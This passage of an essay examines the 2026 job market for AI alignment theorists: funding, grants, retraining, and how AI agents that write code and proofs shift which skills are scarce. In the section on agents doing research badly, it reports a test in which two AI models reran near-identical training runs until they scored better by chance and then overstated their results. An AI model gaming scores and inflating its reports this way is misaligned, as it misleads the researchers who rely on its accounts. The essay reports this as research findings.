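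Anthropic employs at least three people with doctorates in philosophy. Amanda Askell leads its Character team, and the *Shallow review* also lists Joseph Carlsmith and Ben Levinstein among the company's safety researchers. Work on a model's character involves deciding what traits and values it should have, explaining them in writing, and training the model to show them.

Philosophical training helps in deciding which rules a model should learn. Suppose a user asks a model whether her novel is ready to send to publishers, and it isn't. A rule against false statements would let the model praise the one good chapter and say nothing about the rest, while a stricter rule against creating false impressions would not. Someone has to notice this difference, decide which rule is better and write examples that teach it. Engineers can then test the trained model on cases where the two rules give different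 results.

Such tests make this work easier for an employer to judge than most philosophy, though they only show whether the model follows the rule, not whether the rule was right. But there are few of these jobs, and they don't obviously suit new graduates. Levinstein was already a philosophy professor, and Carlsmith had written about the risks of advanced AI for years at Open Philanthropy.

### A rough count of posts

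Nobody publishes a list of theorist jobs, so any total involves guesswork. The figures below start from the headcounts in McAleese's table and the *Shallow reviews*, leave out people who probably do mostly engineering or experiments, and allow for some hiring at Resolution.

| Employer | Theorists in post, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ARC, CORAL, Dovetail and other small theory groups | 14–21 |
| Resolution (including former Timaeus staff) and Simplex | 15–40 |
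| AI companies, including philosophers | 5–20 |
| Total | 34–81 |

The middle row is the least certain because Resolution is new and growing. If a tenth of these people left each year, that would create three to eight vacancies a year. Growth at Resolution could easily add more than that, at least for a year or two. Even 30 vacancies would be few compared with the 687 people who chose MATS's theory track for summer 2026.

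The count excludes universities, which already employ far more mathematicians, physicists and philosophers. A professor can start working on alignment without a new position, provided someone funds the time.

### What the Alignment Project funded

The largest recent attempt to bring academics into the field is the Alignment Project, UK AISI's international fund. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026).

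New partners raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

UK AISI listed its research areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, starting with information theory and cryptography, but its announcement doesn't break down the funding that way. Among twelve of the projects that funders, universities and researchers have described, six seem mainly theoretical, three mainly experimental and three a mixture.

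Several of the theoretical projects apply existing mathematics to AI. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a general model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes another grant to two economists, who will study trust between people and AI.

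The mixed projects often start from a theory and test it on models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta will apply the statistics of rare events to language models. Jiang is tackling much the same problem as ARC, but with existing statistical tools.

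One of the experimental projects, at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, examines whether models can detect when someone is testing them. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The fund also helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which tests a way of teaching models good behaviour partway through their training.

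These 12 aren't a random sample, since universities choose which grants to publicise. Even with a random sample of 12, the theoretical share of all 60 could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. If half the projects were theoretical and received average grants, theory got £13.5 million. If theoretical projects received only half as much each as the others, because they need less computing, theory got £9 million. Either amount is large for a field that employs so few people.

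The fund may not last. UK AISI had expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute still plans other academic grants. In October, its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed one alignment vacancy, for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. Part of its alignment team is now at Resolution, so the institute may fund more theory than it does in-house.

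### How a grant differs from a job

A grant to an academic usually pays somebody who already has a job to change topic. For example, a mathematics professor might win £450,000 over two years. She could spend a fifth of her time on alignment, adding 0.4 person-years of research, and use most of the rest of the money to hire two postdocs, adding another four. An unemployed theorist could apply for one of those posts. If the professor instead spent the money on computing and time away from teaching, the field would gain her work, but the grant would create no job openings.

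Some grants from the Alignment Project pay for full-time work. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that its grant would support five researchers for two years, but their project is experimental. The four Canadian projects get $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. That might pay for a postdoc or two, but a mathematician would have little reason to choose such a short contract over a longer one elsewhere.

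Grants have an advantage in recruitment because a tenured professor risks very little by accepting one, and she can also supervise doctoral students. Timaeus planned a similar arrangement in 2026, a fellowship for tenured academics who wanted to contribute while keeping their posts.

The same security makes it easy to leave alignment. When the grant ends, the professor can return to her old subject, where she has a reputation and knows which journals will publish her. The best measure of these grants would be how many recipients and their students are still working on alignment two years after the last payment. It is too early to know, because the fund announced its first grants only in February 2026.

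### Scientists who move into experiments

Many scientists who retrain for alignment do not become theorists. Jan Kirchner trained in neuroscience, took part in the PIBBSS fellowship and later joined Anthropic, where he does experimental work. Adam Jermyn was an astrophysicist before Open Philanthropy gave him $19,231 for independent technical research on alignment. The *Shallow review* now lists him at Anthropic, where he has worked on interpretability.

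Both cases suggest that a little money at the right time can help a scientist change fields, although either man might have managed without it. Neither case shows that retraining produces theorists. After his doctorate in set theory, Hilton moved in the other direction, from training models with human feedback at OpenAI to theory at ARC.

Most people move towards experimental work because that is where the jobs are. Anthropic's successful fellows have included physicists and mathematicians, who all spend their four months on experimental questions. If 70 of its 200 fellows joined the company and one in ten of those hires came from mathematics or physics, it would have hired seven such people in less than two years. That would be about as many as leave theory posts worldwide in a year, on the more generous estimate above.

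Retraining therefore probably adds more experimenters with scientific training than theorists. This can still be worthwhile if the experiments are useful, and knowing some theory may help a physicist run better ones. But a funder who pays for retraining because theorists are scarce could easily get more experimenters instead.

To find out, programmes would have to record what each participant worked on before, what they hoped to do afterwards, which posts they applied for and what they mainly produced two years later. Suppose 40 of 100 retrained scientists hoped to do theory and ten are doing it. More theory posts would add theorists if most of the other 30 had narrowly missed getting one, but would add very few if most had come to prefer experiments and never applied. A headcount of alumni "in AI safety" would be the same in both cases.

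Resolution's hiring may provide evidence sooner. If its theory posts stay empty for a year at good salaries, people with the right judgement are scarce. If it quickly fills them with strong applicants whom smaller groups had no money to hire, there were too few posts. It could also hire from ARC, CORAL and the universities and grow without increasing the total number of theorists.

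## How AI that writes code and proofs changes which skills are scarce

Resolution is recruiting while AI models write much of the code for experiments and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. When a tool does part of a job cheaply, employers need fewer people who can do only that part. They may want more people for the rest of the job, because each hour spent on it now produces more.

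A hypothetical experimental team has one senior researcher and four juniors, who each work 40 hours a week. Each experiment takes eight hours of the senior's time to plan it and judge the result, and 32 hours of a junior's time to build and run it. Then AI agents cut the junior's part to two hours.

| Invented case | Seniors needed | Juniors needed | Experiments a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 1 | 4 | 5 |
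| With agents, but no more seniors to hire | 1 | ¼ | 5 |
| With agents, and a free choice of whom to hire for five posts | 4 | 1 | 20 |

The team now wants to swap three of its juniors for seniors. If it can't find any, its four juniors have only ten hours of work a week between them. This assumes that juniors can't do the senior's part and that 20 experiments a week are worth running. If only five are worth running, the team doesn't need the extra seniors either.

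### Engineers who direct AI agents

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 described a similar change. Some teams at the leading AI companies had completely changed how they worked within three years and were starting to have agents build whole software features. Senior engineers got far more out of the agents than juniors did, because they noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code and ended up with tangled software that somebody later had to rewrite.

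These organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. This fits their forecast that connectors would become more valuable. In a reply to a reader, MATS added that AI companies expected AI to largely replace iterators' skills in a few years. These companies were already looking for iterators with exceptional research taste, or for people who were partly connectors.

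When a reader asked how well the forecasts from MATS's 2024 interviews had held up, MATS hadn't formally checked. The new forecasts can't be checked yet, because even the shortest one runs until late 2027. Anthropic still hires juniors through its fellowship, but that doesn't contradict a forecast about 2028 or 2030.

Agents have taken over a lot of the coding. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. The blogger also describes how an agent from the start-up Weco spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. But people still set the goals, tests and budgets, so Claude's share of the code overstates its share of the job.

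METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

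These figures are especially relevant to junior jobs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, and the times are best understood as how long a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would take. New fellows are in much the same position when a mentor gives them a well-defined task.

Most work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and a familiar codebase, and models seem to do much worse at this kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A junior employee who has spent a year on a project may therefore be safer than METR's figures suggest, although this doesn't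 help someone still looking for a first job.

Even so, AI already seems to be speeding up research at the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied one company closely. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It is also unclear how faster research will affect hiring, since a company that gets twice as much from each researcher may decide that it needs fewer of them, or that each one is now worth hiring at a higher salary.

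Cutting junior posts could also worsen the shortage of seniors. Researchers learn to judge experiments partly by running many of them. In the invented team, one junior would eventually have to replace four seniors. Each employer would rather hire a senior someone else has trained. If employers stop training juniors, fellowships will have to train more of them, and will need to teach them to spot an agent's mistakes as well as to program.

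### What agents still do badly

Agents have much more trouble with research when nobody has laid out the steps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on AI chips to invent a training method. The aim was to match a recent method, unknown to both, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

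On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the researchers put the gain at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, then overstated how good and original their results were. The researchers had to check everything themselves. Agents like these save employers a lot of typing, but they also create work for someone experienced enough to recognise when a result is due to chance.

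Owen and Bye found that AI models still had difficulty carrying out an idea. Newer models that had probably seen the published method still fell short of it, and GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it. Experimentalists are therefore still needed for more than supplying ideas. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving, and both of the original two models already have successors.

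In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, but the pattern is what MATS's interviewees would have predicted.

Models also do worse when a task depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer marks the answers at once. It is much harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because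 the choice may take years to prove good or bad.

For now, companies divide the work between agents and people. In November 2026, the UK AISI's *Technical primer* described agents that write code, repair research software and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Proofs that AI finds and people check

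Mathematical proofs are easier to check than research directions, and AI has become very good at finding proofs. In July 2026, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett noted in *The summer AI ate math* (2026) that a few months earlier, such a result could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. In September, mathematicians used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In October, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

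People often still contribute to such results. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, something computer scientists had sought for decades. According to their account, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), an AI model produced the main ideas, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

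Verification can take a lot of skilled labour. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. At least one system solved seven of them. Grading the 39 solutions took about 30 experts two days, or roughly a day and a half of expert time per solution. The experts often found that solutions worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result.

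That was in June, and the models have improved since. A notice in *Research Highlights* about the project's third round, in October, describes quick progress but clear gaps in citation and exposition. Software can also check every logical step of a proof if someone translates it into a formal language. This could remove most of the referees' work, but a person would still have to check that the formal theorem matches what its authors meant.

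### What remains of a theorist's week

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no help. Extending the theorem about agents and world models took the imagined theorist a week, but a language model could plausibly do most of that work in an afternoon. The theorist would still have to decide which definition of a world model matters for safety.

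Much of alignment theory consists of decisions like this, because many of its problems have no agreed statement to give a model. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. Without a test, nobody can confidently predict how long theorists will keep this part of the job.

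The effect will differ between agendas. ARC can score a proposed algorithm for estimating rare failures by running it, and a model can attempt the proofs about supervision that UK AISI has asked for once someone has specified the assumptions. In both cases, AI could do much of the work of a newly hired mathematician. It will help less with defining what it means for an agent to have a goal, because writing code and proofs was never the slow part of that work.

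AI is most likely to replace mathematicians who mostly solve problems set by others. A theory group with one person who is good at setting problems might once have hired three such mathematicians, but could now buy computing time instead. One young mathematician worried that university administrators would make the same choice, because a professor's AI budget might be a twentieth of the cost of a postdoc.

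### Mathematicians who are thinking of leaving

That comment comes from a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in pure mathematics, that three mathematicians at MIT ran in September and early October 2026. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that 69.9% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) adds that only 9% had become more likely to stay, 76% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

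The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. The survey also measures changes in expectations, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who has already resigned.

One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about the risk to humanity and thought they could make a difference. Three others wrote that the dangers of AI mattered far more than its effect on mathematics. Alignment programmes want to reach people like these four, but four comments can't show how many mathematicians will actually move.

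Application numbers don't yet show it either. The summer's results in mathematics can't have caused the large increases at MATS and ARENA, which came earlier. Iliad explained that it added new groups of fellows because it had enough good applicants, but that doesn't mean it had more than before. The best evidence would be a comparison of how many mathematicians applied to each programme in rounds that opened before and after July 2026.

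If many do apply, employers may find them harder to assess than earlier applicants. A record of original theorems, which Kosoy asked for, is weaker evidence if the theorems date from 2026, because the applicant may have done little more than write up what an AI proved. One doctoral student in the survey avoids AI to learn properly, and sees students who use it publish more. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that universities rely less on papers when they hire, and more on talks, discussion and long-term collaboration. Alignment groups could do the same, but it would take up more of senior people's time.

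### Would theorists become more valuable?

If AI cuts the time a proof takes from two months to an afternoon, someone who can choose the right thing to prove may get through ten times as many ideas in a year. Someone must also decide which of the AI agents' conceptual arguments to believe, and METR's results suggest that people are still better at this. If agents produce many more arguments, employers should want more people who can tell which ones are good.

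AI could also open experimental jobs, such as those at Timaeus, to theorists with little experience writing software. One survey respondent, whose research involves a lot of programming, estimated that AI had made them dozens or even hundreds of times more efficient at writing code. A mathematician with a good idea about how models learn may soon be able to test it without hiring an engineer, and would then be close to what MATS calls a connector. But the same respondent complained of losing control over code that was too long to review. Mathematicians who can't recognise bad code will make the same mistakes that senior engineers see junior engineers make.

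The first objection is that there are few posts. About 2,000 people earn American doctorates in mathematics and statistics each year. If one in 20 of them applied for theory jobs in alignment, there would be 100 more applicants a year for perhaps 30 vacancies, even with rapid growth at Resolution. Most of the newcomers would be strongest at proving theorems, a skill that AI has made less scarce. They would add much less to the supply of research taste, which was already short.

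Demand for theorists may not rise either, even if AI makes each one more productive. Funders who doubt that agent foundations will help won't pay for more of it just because its proofs take less work. Funders who like it may find that existing groups using good models can do everything they wanted from a larger staff.

AI may also learn to formulate problems. Another survey respondent now spends less time on the details of proofs and more on the overall picture and on formulating problems, but expects AI to overtake them at these too within about a year. This is one person's guess, and METR's judgement tasks suggest it may take longer. But few mathematicians at the start of 2026 would have predicted that summer's results.

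A physicist who moves into alignment now may need several years to become good at choosing problems, and AI may be better at it by then. A theorist who already has that judgement can use the new tools immediately. AI progress therefore gives employers a stronger reason to hire and keep experienced theorists than to retrain large numbers of new ones, at least while people remain better than AI at deciding what is worth proving.
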